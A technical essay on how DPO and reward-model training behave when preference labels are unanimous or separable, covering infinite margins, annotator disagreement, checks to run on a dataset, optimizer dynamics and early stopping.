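The paper's appendix supports this reading. Azar and colleagues show there that IPO's loss has infinitely many minimizers when one of three responses is never compared, because the loss fixes only the ratio of the other two responses' probabilities. The reported curves would make sense if c had lost a comparison that the printed dataset omits. Their general claim that DPO gives zero probability to any response that never wins is correct for responses that have lost at least once. This includes every losing response in a dataset with one label per pair, so the concern still applies in practice.

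In a last experiment, Azar and colleagues compare DPO and IPO on four responses with preference probabilities between 1% and 99%, some of them cyclic. They report that stronger regularization keeps IPO near the reference but does not do so for DPO. At β = 0.1, DPO favors a response that wins 99% of the time against one opponent but only 25% against each of the other two. IPO favors a response that wins 75% of the time against every opponent. With exact probabilities, however, no preference is deterministic, so DPO's best margins are finite and its optimum approaches the reference as β grows. If all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit also ranks responses by their total wins. The response IPO favored has 2.25 expected wins against its three opponents, and the response DPO favored has 1.49, so IPO's choice should come first under DPO too. The reported difference probably comes from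 label sampling or unfinished training, so it is weak evidence about DPO's optimum.

### Where the probability can go

If only two responses are possible, any probability removed from the loser goes to the winner. A language model can produce many others, and the DPO loss does not determine which of them receive that probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes unanimous labels in this setting, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. The loss is then a sum of separate terms, one per pair, and each term approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity. To minimize the loss, the ratio of each loser's probability to its winner's must therefore approach zero, for any β above zero.

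A policy minimizes the DPO loss exactly when it puts all its probability on responses that never lost and gives every winner a probability above zero. A softmax policy can only approach this optimum, because it never outputs an exact zero. The winners' probabilities can be tiny, so an optimal policy may put nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the training data.

In the sky question, a policy that rarely produces the preferred response can have a lower loss than one that almost always does. Suppose that β is 1, the reference is equally likely to produce A and B, and the only label favors A. One policy produces A 99% of the time and B 0.001% of the time. Another produces A 0.1% of the time and B once in a billion responses, and otherwise writes something that no judge has ever seen. The second policy's loss is about ten times lower, because its ratio of A to B is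 a million to one instead of 99,000 to one.

Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they look, since preference datasets have one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of parameters. The assumption that pairs don't overlap is mild, because pairs from different prompts are separate by construction. The assumption that a model can adjust the probability of each response independently is a real simplification, because a language model's responses share parameters. This sharing may prevent some of the strange optima and may also cause others.

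Fisch and colleagues show how sharing parameters can do harm by analyzing a bag-of-words policy, which draws each word of a response independently from a single distribution over the vocabulary. Each word has one parameter, all parameters start at zero, and the winner and loser have the same length. Every gradient step then changes each word's parameter in proportion to how many more times the word occurs in the winner than in the loser. The parameters of words that occur equally often in both stay at zero. The word with the largest excess gets the largest parameter, and in the limit the policy produces only that word, or only the tied words if several share the largest excess.

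Suppose the vocabulary has five words, the winner is "blue light scatters more" and the loser is "blue light scatters less". The two differ only in their last word, so training raises the parameter for "more" and lowers the parameter for "less" by the same amount.

| Parameter of "more" | Log-ratio gap $h$ | Winner | Loser | "more more more more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
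| 1 | 2 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.06% | 0.001% | 24% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0005% | 0.0000002% | 81% |

The gap grows as intended, and with β = 1 the implied preference probability in the last row is 99.97%. But the winner is about 300 times less likely than at the start. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the winner's probability never rises during such training. The probability itself can rise briefly, as in the second row, before the limit forces it down. It falls fastest when the winner and loser are similar, because most of the winner's words then gain nothing from training and lose probability to the few that do.

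The example shows that winners can lose probability in a model with shared parameters, even when the labels have no noise and the loss falls at every step. It doesn't imply that a real language model would produce this kind of gibberish, because a real model predicts each word from its context and can learn to write "more" after "scatters" without repeating it everywhere.

### Does a separate reward model help?

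Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust than DPO to unanimous labels because it trains a separate reward model. They observe that the ideal rewards under such labels are infinite, but reward models in practice stay well short of them, and earlier work found it important to regularize the reward model. In their account, this underfitting keeps the final policy close to the reference, and DPO loses that protection by skipping the reward model.

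The explanation is plausible, but the protection doesn't come from having two stages. A reward model is trained with the same logistic loss on the same labels, so its maximum-likelihood rewards are infinite in the same cases. Azar and colleagues prove that the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for a given reward function equals the loss of that reward function. So if the loss approaches zero over a sequence of reward models, the DPO loss of their optimal policies does too, and the probabilities of the losing responses go to zero.

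Suppose we stop training the reward model when A's reward exceeds B's by 5. After the second stage, the odds of A over B are $e^{5/\beta}$ times the reference odds. A DPO run that stops at a margin of 5 multiplies the odds by the same factor, so stopping DPO early has the same effect on the ratio of winner to loser as stopping the reward model early.

Fisch and colleagues make the related argument that any reward model with real-valued outputs avoids the degenerate optima because its preference probabilities can't be exactly zero. This is true, but a DPO policy with finite weights never gives a response exactly zero probability either. The size of the reward differences is what matters, and maximum likelihood alone doesn't keep them small. Developers also don't necessarily train reward models more briefly than policies. In Fisch and colleagues' summarization experiments, the training schedule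 covered the 30,000 preference pairs about six times for the reward models and about five times for the policies.

A separate reward model has two advantages. First, developers can limit it directly, for example by penalizing large rewards or using a smaller network, and can check its scores before using them to train a policy. Second, the policy training stage applies the KL penalty to the whole policy, including responses outside the preference data. With finite rewards, that stage has a single optimum, so probability can't drift to arbitrary responses as it can under the DPO loss.

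Suppose the reference model gives A 10%, B 10% and all other responses 80%, and the reward model scores them 2.5, −2.5 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives A 60%, B 0.4% and the rest 39.5%. With β = 5, it gives A 16%, B 6% and the rest 78%, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. At the same margin of 5, the DPO loss fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's, whereas the second stage of the two-stage method determines the whole policy. But β can keep that policy near the reference only if the rewards are bounded. If the rewards of A and B kept moving apart without limit, B's probability would fall toward zero and A's would approach 100% in the two-stage method too.

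This dependence on finite rewards is easy to miss in theoretical work on DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) writes the loss on a dataset in terms of how often each response beat another, but mainly studies the population version, which replaces observed win shares with true Bradley-Terry probabilities. These probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 when rewards are finite, so a pair whose true probability is 0.8 can no longer look unanimous by chance. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) restricts its analysis to policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that the training loss attains its minimum, which it doesn't under separation.

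In their learning theory, Wills and colleagues assume for most of their main results that the log odds of the true preference are finite, and they leave deterministic preferences to future work. The assumption concerns what people prefer, so a pair with a true preference probability of 0.8 can still have only one label. For finite datasets, they handle such pairs by clipping every score to a fixed range, which keeps the loss bounded. If a pair has one label and its scores can vary freely within the range, the best fit puts the winner at the top and the loser at the bottom, so the width of the range determines how confident the model becomes.

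Their performance measure, contextual preference accuracy, also can't detect runaway confidence. It measures how often the policy favors the preferred response over the other one more strongly than the reference model does, so a margin of 1 counts the same as a margin of 1,000.

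## Checking a dataset before training

Four checks, listed from least to most effort, show whether a preference dataset has a finite best fit. If it doesn't, the next step is to find out how many of its unanimous labels would stay unanimous with more judges.

### Counting labels and repeated responses

After responses with identical text are merged, the relevant counts are the number of labels on each pair and the number of pairs containing each response. In the common format, both counts are always 1, so every pair fails Ford's condition on its own and the second check adds no information.

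The number of labels in a file may differ from the number of judges. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare groups of annotators who had judged the same items, but two of the four candidate datasets didn't allow this. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, and its original release left out the pairs with the most disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) later published the individual annotations, including those for the missing pairs.

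### The win graph of each prompt

If some pairs have several labels, or some responses appear in several pairs, you can build a win graph for each prompt, with an arrow from winner to loser for every label and arrows in both directions for a tie. The next step is to find the graph's strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which you can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. Standard algorithms do this in time proportional to the number of labels, so it is practical even for millions of pairs.

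A pair has a finite fitted margin if both its items are in the same component, but not if it joins two components. This is Ford's condition applied to each pair. In Butler and Whelan's example of four teams, the components are {a, b} and {c, d}, and only the game between a and c joins them. The useful number to record for a whole dataset is the share of pairs that join two components.

A dataset passes this test if every pair lies inside a component. In that case, no model of any size can keep lowering its loss by growing its margins forever, because some label would always contradict them. If the dataset fails, we know only that freely adjustable scores have no finite best fit. A reward model with few features may still have a finite best fit, because labels on different prompts can conflict.

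### A linear program for linear reward heads

Some reward models keep the language model's features fixed and train only a linear layer on top. For these there is an exact test. As before, let $d_i$ be the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison $i$. One of the two linear programs in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* then becomes

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w^\top d_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top d_i \ge 0 \text{ for every } i, \quad -1 \le w_k \le 1 \text{ for every } k.$$

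Setting $w = 0$ always satisfies the constraints and gives a sum of zero. A maximum above zero means some $w$ ranks at least one pair correctly and none incorrectly, which is separation. The limits on the coefficients keep a separating $w$ from growing without bound.

The other program searches for evidence of overlap, namely positive weights $u_i$ for which $\sum_i u_i d_i = 0$. If such weights exist, separation is impossible, because a separating $w$ would make $\sum_i u_i\,w^\top d_i$ positive when this sum must be zero.

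Suppose the features are length in hundreds of words and number of examples, and three pairs have winner-minus-loser differences of (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, 0). The data are separated, because $w = (1, 1)$ gives $w^\top d_i$ values of 3, 0 and 1. They are also completely separated, because $w = (0.5, 1)$ gives 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which are all positive. Maximizing the smallest $w^\top d_i$ instead of the sum tests for complete separation directly. Adding a pair whose winner is 100 words shorter and has one fewer example gives a fourth difference of (−1, −1). Only $w = 0$ then satisfies the constraints, and the four differences cancel when weighted by 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the best fit is finite.

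The quick check in the paper's software looks for non-zero coefficients. It can give wrong answers when features are redundant, because a redundant feature can have a non-zero coefficient without changing any score. Checking the maximum itself is safer. Rounding errors can also cause wrong answers, since the test depends on telling zero from almost zero. In the data on visits to Lake Somerville, an overly strict tolerance made three coefficients look infinite instead of one. Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids this but is slower.

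Running time depends on how much detail one wants. On data about 6,544 voters, confirming overlap for one model took 0.42 seconds, while a full diagnosis of another took about 35 minutes. Overlap can often be confirmed quickly from a subset of the data, because if the subset overlaps and its differences span all the features, the full dataset overlaps too.

Fitting the model and looking for large coefficients does not reliably show whether the data are separated. With a different link function, the coefficient for Lake Somerville's annual fee was only 0.72, with a small standard error, even though the data are separated. In another example, the software warned of fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 even though the data overlapped. Large margins in a training log are ambiguous for the same reason.

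The test is most informative for models of moderate size. A linear layer with 4,096 features fitted to 170,000 pairs has 0.024 features per pair, far below the threshold of one half for coin-flip labels. It may well have a finite best fit, unless the labels are highly predictable from the features.

### Large networks

When training changes the whole network, the features change too, so the linear program no longer applies. If parameters far outnumber pairs, it is sensible to assume the pairs are separable and look for evidence against this.

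The best evidence that a dataset can't be separated is a pair with contradictory labels, which no number of parameters can fit. Two nearly identical pairs with opposite labels are much weaker evidence, because a network can learn to tell them apart. If a model still ranks some training pairs incorrectly after long training, it may lack the capacity to separate the data, especially if most of its weights are frozen, or the optimizer may just be slow. Retraining on random labels can help distinguish these explanations, because a network that fits them has plenty of capacity.

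If a reward model with a linear last layer ranks every training pair correctly, the pairs are separable. For a DPO policy, perfect training accuracy is strong evidence of separability but not quite proof, because scaling up the last layer doesn't scale the log probabilities in proportion. Accuracy on held-out pairs is not evidence either way, since a model can rank every training pair correctly and still get a third of new ones wrong.

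### What unanimous votes are worth

Most preference datasets will fail these checks, so it matters what we can infer about judges in general from a unanimous label. If 80% of judges prefer response A, three independent judges will all choose the same response, A or B, with probability $0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.52$, and five will do so with probability $0.8^5 + 0.2^5 = 0.33$.

We can also ask how much dissent a unanimous vote leaves possible. If a share $q$ of all judges would dissent, the chance that $n$ judges all choose A is $(1-q)^n$. The usual 95% limit is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

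$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten votes, $0.05^{1/10}$ is 0.74, so up to 26% of judges could dissent. For a single vote, the limit is 95%. The last column of the table gives the margin corresponding to each limit.

| Agreeing votes | Chance of unanimity if 80% prefer A | Dissent still possible | Lowest margin still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95% | −2.9 |
| 2 | 68% | 78% | −1.2 |
| 3 | 52% | 63% | −0.5 |
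| 5 | 33% | 45% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 11% | 26% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1% | 14% | 1.8 |

At 95% confidence, fewer than five votes, all for A, can't rule out that a majority of all judges prefer B. It takes 59 such votes to bring the upper limit on the share who prefer B down to 5%. More unanimous votes raise the lowest plausible margin between A and B, but they never set an upper limit on it. The calculation assumes that the judges are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter.

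### How often judges disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four judges each, and the full version of HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five judges each. They counted a pair as disputed if judges disagreed about the winner, unless all the judges were indifferent or had only slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 are disputed. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one judge who significantly preferred it.

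Three of the researchers classified 50 disputed pairs from each dataset by the cause of disagreement. Length was the most common cause, contributing in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also frequent causes. Errors in the responses contributed in only 14% and 24% of pairs, respectively. More careful judges would not remove most of the disagreement, because much of it is a matter of taste.

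Jha reanalyzed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a possible answer. On 27.6% of pairs, each group was unanimous, but the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those. Jha takes this as a sign that labels depend on whom a project hires. But chance alone could produce a similar number, and two agreeing votes are weak evidence under either explanation. If all four judges came from one population split 80 to 20, about 11% of such pairs would have opposite winners ($2 \times 0.64 \times 0.04 / 0.68^2$).

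Researchers often summarize agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Narrower criteria can raise agreement. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a paper on how AI agents should handle private information, two judges agreed on the preferred response 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. But expertise and a shared framework don't guarantee high agreement. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), the three senior team leads responsible for applying a framework each judged the same 450 comparisons, and their kappa was 0.14. All three still favored the trained models over the baseline overall, so conclusions about averages can hold even when judges often disagree about individual pairs.

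Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. The judges in *PrivacyAlign* agreed 76% of the time on whether a response left out something relevant, but kappa was only 0.12, largely because they rarely judged that anything was missing. Raw agreement is therefore worth reporting alongside kappa.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's own confidence can be used to identify the pairs people dispute. They scored the models on held-out pairs by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.46, and one trained on every individual label scored 0.44. A model that predicts a range of rewards for each response scored 0.62, which is better but still far from reliable.

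### How datasets lose their disagreements

Most datasets reduce several votes to one label before training. A 3-to-2 vote then has the same effect as a 5-to-0 vote, as Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*.

Majority voting also exaggerates the preferences a model learns from many similar pairs. If 80% of judges prefer the fuller explanation in every pair, a majority of five judges will prefer it 94% of the time. A model trained on individual votes would settle at a margin of 1.39, and one trained on majority labels at 2.79. The exaggeration occurs even when shared features keep the best fit finite.

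Huang and colleagues estimate how reliable each annotator is, infer the most likely preference for each pair, and give pairs with less agreement a lower weight in the DPO loss. However, their formula gives an evenly split vote at least half the weight of a unanimous one. The weighting also doesn't make the optimum finite, because each pair still has only one label, and its loss under any positive weight keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in that label.

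In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to rate each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, to discourage noncommittal ratings. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were more than two points apart, and excluded from training the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This filtering raised kappa from 0.49 for the raw ratings to 0.84 and then 0.88.

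If five people rate a pair −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2, keeping only the three closest ratings leaves 1, 1 and 2, which turns a 3-to-2 vote into a unanimous one. This rule sensibly aims to remove careless ratings and pairs without a clear winner, and the reward models trained on the data did very well on benchmarks. But the final kappa describes ratings that the procedure selected for agreement, so it shouldn't count as evidence that people agree.

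NVIDIA has used similar procedures repeatedly. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that quality control for the original dataset also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe its successor in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The newer dataset has 40,476 pairs and a kappa of 0.89 after filtering, and they attribute the high agreement partly to strict recruitment and quality control and partly to the filter itself.

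Labels from a single AI judge involve no vote. GPT-4 alone labeled two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model scores each response separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. If such scores decide the winner of each pair, all labels for a prompt agree with one ranking, so the win graph has no loops apart from ties, however many pairs one adds.

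A single label also hides the judge's own inconsistency. Jha tested three open-weight models on MultiPref and found that swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 45%, 25% and 24% of pairs. Changing only the required output format had an even larger effect, with one judge agreeing with itself on just 47% of 500 pairs. Nobody would notice this in a dataset that records one verdict in one order and one format. Stronger models may be steadier, but repeated verdicts from any one model share its biases, so ten of them are worth less than the table's ten independent votes. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner on 74% of disputed pairs and 73% of pairs with high agreement. (On HelpSteer2 it was somewhat more cautious about disputed pairs, at 57% against 65%.)

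When the label depends only on which model wrote a response, the margin describes how the two models differ, not how many people prefer one response to the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if winners and losers come independently from a "good" and a "bad" generator, the correct Bradley-Terry score of a response is the logarithm of how much more likely the good generator is to produce it than the bad one. This score is finite for any response that both generators could write.

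### More votes or more pairs

A budget of 12,000 labels can cover 12,000 pairs once or 4,000 pairs three times. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) includes this choice among its set-ups. Suppose 80% of judges prefer one response in every pair. Labeling each pair once produces 12,000 unanimous pairs, about 2,400 of which favor the less popular response. With three votes each, about 1,920 of the 4,000 pairs have split votes and therefore a finite margin. Of the other 2,080, which are unanimous, only about 32 favor the less popular response.

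Comparing more responses per prompt produces conflicting votes less often than collecting repeated votes on the same pair. If the better response in each pair has an 80% chance of winning any vote, three votes on a single pair conflict 48% of the time, while three responses with one vote on each of the three possible pairs produce a cycle only 16% of the time.

The case for more pairs is strongest when only the ranking matters. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This is true for picking the best of several responses, and a model probably learns more about ranking from new prompts than from second labels on old ones. But the right order isn't enough for DPO, because the size of the margin determines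 how far the policy moves from the reference model.

Adding more pairs also stops helping if their labels are poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small, carefully labeled set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved results steadily. The project's human labels cost between $0.10 and $0.70 each. At those prices, two more votes on each of 170,000 pairs would cost between $34,000 and $238,000.

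Some pairs can get more votes than others. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) finds that a limited annotation budget is better used on pairs for which the current reward model predicts a small margin, though its experiments used simulated judges. If people are divided on those pairs, a single vote is also most likely to mislead there. But reward models are bad at recognizing disputed pairs, so a small predicted margin may reflect gaps in what the model has learned more than disagreement among people.

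*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) considers a related choice, in which annotators first pick the best of several candidates as the winner. It recommends more candidates per comparison when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons when labels are cheap. But the extra effort goes into finding a better winner rather than getting a second opinion, so it doesn't produce conflicting labels.

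Response times could provide some of the same information as extra votes with almost no added effort, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues used response times to match the performance of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data.

A project that can afford only one vote per pair can still measure disagreement by collecting a second vote on a small random sample. If a share $p$ of judges prefers one response, two independent votes differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 32% when $p$ is 0.8. A second vote on 500 pairs estimates the average disagreement rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points and costs at most $350 at Skywork's prices. The project can use this estimate to choose the strength of a prior or the amount of label smoothing, but it won't know which of the other pairs people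 would dispute.

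## How fast confidence grows in training, and when to stop

A best fit with infinite margins does no harm if training stops while the margins are still modest, so the risk depends on how fast they grow. Under plain gradient descent, they grow ever more slowly, and a large β can keep the policy near the reference for a very long time. Adam, the optimizer used in most language-model training, removes much of this delay.

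### The growth rate for one pair

Suppose that A and B are the only possible responses, that the policy has one logit for each, and that the only label favors A. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, raises A's logit at the rate $\beta\sigma(-m)$ and lowers B's at the same rate. The log-ratio gap $h$ therefore grows at twice that rate, and the margin $m = \beta h$ grows at

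$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2\beta^2\,\sigma(-m) = \frac{2\beta^2}{1+e^m}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1+e^m$ and integrating from $m = 0$ gives

$$m + e^m - 1 = 2\beta^2 t.$$

The time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Once $m$ is large, the exponential dominates and $m$ is close to $\log(2\beta^2 t)$. Every tenfold increase in training time then adds about 2.3 to the margin, so its growth slows sharply but it still increases without limit.

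The table shows how long the policy takes to reach $h = 5$, where the odds of A over B are 148 times the reference odds, and how large $h$ becomes in longer runs.

| β | Margin at $h = 5$ | Time to reach $h = 5$ | $h$ after 10,000 units | $h$ after 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 57 | 53 | 99 |
| 1 | 5 | 76 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 182,000 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

A larger β speeds up the margin's growth by a factor of β², but it also raises the margin that corresponds to $h = 5$, and the time needed grows exponentially with that margin. For small β the two effects roughly balance, and the policy reaches $h = 5$ fastest at a β of about 0.4, in 26 units of time. At β = 3 the exponential growth dominates, and the policy takes about 2,400 times as long as at β = 1. A large β therefore greatly delays the drift but doesn't change where it ends.

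These units don't translate into steps of a real run, because in a language model the 2 in the formula is replaced by the squared length of the gradient of $h$ with respect to all the weights, which can be large and changes during training.

### Why Adam shortens the delay

Gradient descent slows down because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of that weight's recent gradient size, so its steps shrink much less.

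*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) analyzes Adam on separable data when every step uses the whole dataset. The analysis covers networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, and assumes that training drives the loss to zero. With a constant or slowly decaying learning rate, the loss then falls exponentially, so the smallest margin grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than its logarithm. The rate depends almost entirely on β₂, the decay setting for Adam's running average of squared gradients. At a common value of 0.999, the formula gives a rate of about 0.0005 per step.

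At that rate, a margin of 15 takes about 30,000 steps, while gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would need 18 million in the two-response example. A large β therefore protects much less under Adam than the table suggests. This probably helps explain why Azar and colleagues, who used Adam, saw their small DPO policies become deterministic at every β.

The analysis leaves out Adam's stability constant, a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If training ran forever, this constant would eventually dominate and make Adam behave like gradient descent, but Gronich and Vardi note that in practice it typically stays negligible. A learning rate that decays quickly also slows the growth, though for the schedules they consider the margin still grows as a power of time.

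### Many pairs at once

With many pairs and shared parameters, the margins can't all grow at the same rate. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens in logistic regression with complete separation. If the learning rate is small enough, the coefficients follow

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; w^\top d_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

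where $d_i$ is again the winner's features minus the loser's. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of $w$ thus grows without limit, while its direction settles on that of $\hat{w}$. Among all vectors of a given length, the one in this direction has the largest minimum margin. Researchers call this an implicit bias, because nothing in the loss asks for that direction in particular.

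Late in training, each pair's weight in the gradient is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin, so the pairs with the smallest margins dominate every update. Training keeps turning $w$ toward the direction that raises those margins fastest. In the limit, only these pairs, the support vectors, determine the direction of $w$.

Suppose there are two features, clarity and brevity. The winner is only clearer in the first pair, only shorter in the second, and both in the third, so the difference vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then $\hat{w} = (1, 1)$, and if training starts from zero, the third margin is always twice each of the other two. When the first two margins reach 3, the third is 6, and the third pair has about a nineteenth of the weight of either other pair in the gradient. The model gives the winners of the first two pairs a 95% chance of being preferred and the winner of the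 third 99.8%. Each pair has one label, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from the features and contains no information about how many judges would agree.

The loss falls as $1/t$, but the direction of $w$ approaches its limit only as $1/\log t$. However, *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) shows that $w$ roughly lines up with its final direction much earlier than this rate suggests. After that, more training mostly makes the scores larger without changing their relative sizes much.

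### Sasaki and Sato's study of DPO

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this result to DPO by treating each margin as a linear function of the change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$:

$$m_i \approx \Phi_i^\top \Delta\theta, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x_i) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x_i)\big],$$

with the gradients taken at the start of training. This turns DPO into a logistic regression with features $\Phi_i$. They then assume separability, meaning that some $\Delta\theta$ gives every pair a positive margin. Under these two assumptions, Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies, and a limited set of support pairs determines the direction of the update.

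To test this, they added up each pair's gradient weight $\sigma(-m_i)$ over training and measured the share held by the top 10% of 1,000 pairs. That share would be 10% if all pairs counted equally. For GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million), it was 11% after one epoch (one pass through the data) and reached 40% and 44% after 1,000 epochs. The share rose faster in larger models, from 12% to 52% for Llama-3-8B and from 11% to 44% for Mistral-7B in only three epochs. In a separate calculation with 100 pairs, at most 14 could be support pairs for GPT-2 Small and at most 11 for GPT-2 Medium. That calculation requires every linearized margin to be positive along the measured update, so it also supports the separability assumption for those pairs.

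They also found that over 90% of the entries in a typical $\Phi_i$ were close to zero in all five models they examined, including Gemma-2-9B. The winning and losing responses share much of their text, and the gradients from the shared parts cancel. This finding is about which weights change and has little to do with how confident the model becomes.

The concentration of weight on hard pairs is weaker evidence for a maximum-margin limit than it looks. The logistic loss gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly, so the hard pairs' share of the total grows whether or not the data are separable. For example, two identical pairs with opposite labels make separation impossible, but their weights would always sum to 1, so they would end up among the most heavily weighted pairs.

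The figures for the larger models are also hard to explain as running totals. Llama's share rose from 12% to 42% in the second epoch. No pair's weight can exceed 1, so if both epochs had the same number of steps, a running total could produce that rise only if the average weight in the first epoch was below about 0.2. But every weight starts at 0.5, and after one epoch the totals were still almost evenly spread.

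Linearization is a reasonable approximation while the weights stay close to their starting values, but the theorem describes what happens as they move infinitely far away, so the approximation and the theorem's limit can't both hold exactly. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may fail during the training of large models. They also measured how far a policy can move. On 100 pairs, GPT-2 Medium's average log probability fell from −247 to −308 for winners and from −259 to −437 for losers between the first epoch and the thousandth.

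The gap between the two was 12 after one epoch, 54 after 100 and 129 after 1,000. The last tenfold increase in training therefore added 75. If the gap grew like $\log t$, that increase would have added about 21, half as much as the hundredfold increase before it. A small β, which makes early growth nearly linear, or an adaptive optimizer could explain the difference.

The choice of optimizer also affects which pairs matter in the end. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam with a decaying learning rate also maximizes the smallest margin in linear models, but with the size of the largest coefficient held fixed instead of the overall length. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam converges to the same direction as gradient descent if its stability constant is kept fixed and positive. Gronich and Vardi find that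 with a constant learning rate and more than two layers, the direction depends on where training started. So the dataset alone doesn't determine which pairs are support pairs, though the margins grow in all these cases.

### Early stopping

If training passes through sensible models on its way toward an infinite best fit, we can stop it at one of them. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works in an idealized setting. The features are normally distributed, the labels follow a true logistic model with a constant amount of noise, and there are at least as many features as observations, so the training data are always separable.

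If training stops at a well-chosen time, the expected loss on new data approaches its lowest possible value as the dataset grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Without stopping, the expected loss goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a fixed positive level. Stopping can also improve the ranking. In some of these problems, any model that fits every training label needs exponentially more data to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while a model stopped early needs only polynomially more.

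One of their rules is to stop when the training loss falls to the level that the true coefficients would achieve on the same data. Nobody knows that level in practice, but the rule suggests a rough check for preference data. If 80% of judges preferred one response in every pair, the true probabilities would give an average loss of $-0.8\log 0.8 - 0.2\log 0.2$, or about 0.50. A training loss of 0.1 on such data would mean the model was far too confident. If some pairs are clear-cut, the appropriate level is lower, and collecting second votes on a sample of pairs can help estimate it.

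A single stopping time also can't suit every pair. Suppose each pair has its own parameters, as in the two-response example, and β is 1. A pair on which 80% of judges agree reaches its proper margin of 1.39 after 2.2 units of time. A pair on which 99% agree needs a margin of 4.6, which takes 51 units. The model would predict 80% agreement on both pairs if training stopped at 2.2 units, and 99% on both if it stopped at 51. If a pair's only label favors the less popular response, training moves the margin the wrong way from the first step, so no stopping time gives the proper margin.

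Shared parameters can make this problem less severe. Thousands of pairs support a general preference for clear explanations, so the model can learn it quickly, while fitting the exceptions one by one takes longer. If training stopped in between, the model would have large margins where many general preferences favor the same response and small margins elsewhere. The proof assumes a favorable case, in which one set of coefficients generates all the preferences. It is unclear how closely language models resemble this case.

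Early stopping is also related to penalizing large coefficients. Wu and colleagues compare the coefficients after $t$ steps of gradient descent from zero, at learning rate $\eta$, with those that fit best under an added penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. The angle between the two coefficient vectors is never more than 45 degrees, and the early-stopped vector is between 0.59 and 3.4 times as long as the penalized one. So training ten times as long is loosely comparable to using a penalty one tenth as strong. The advantage of a penalty is that the result no longer depends on when the run ends.

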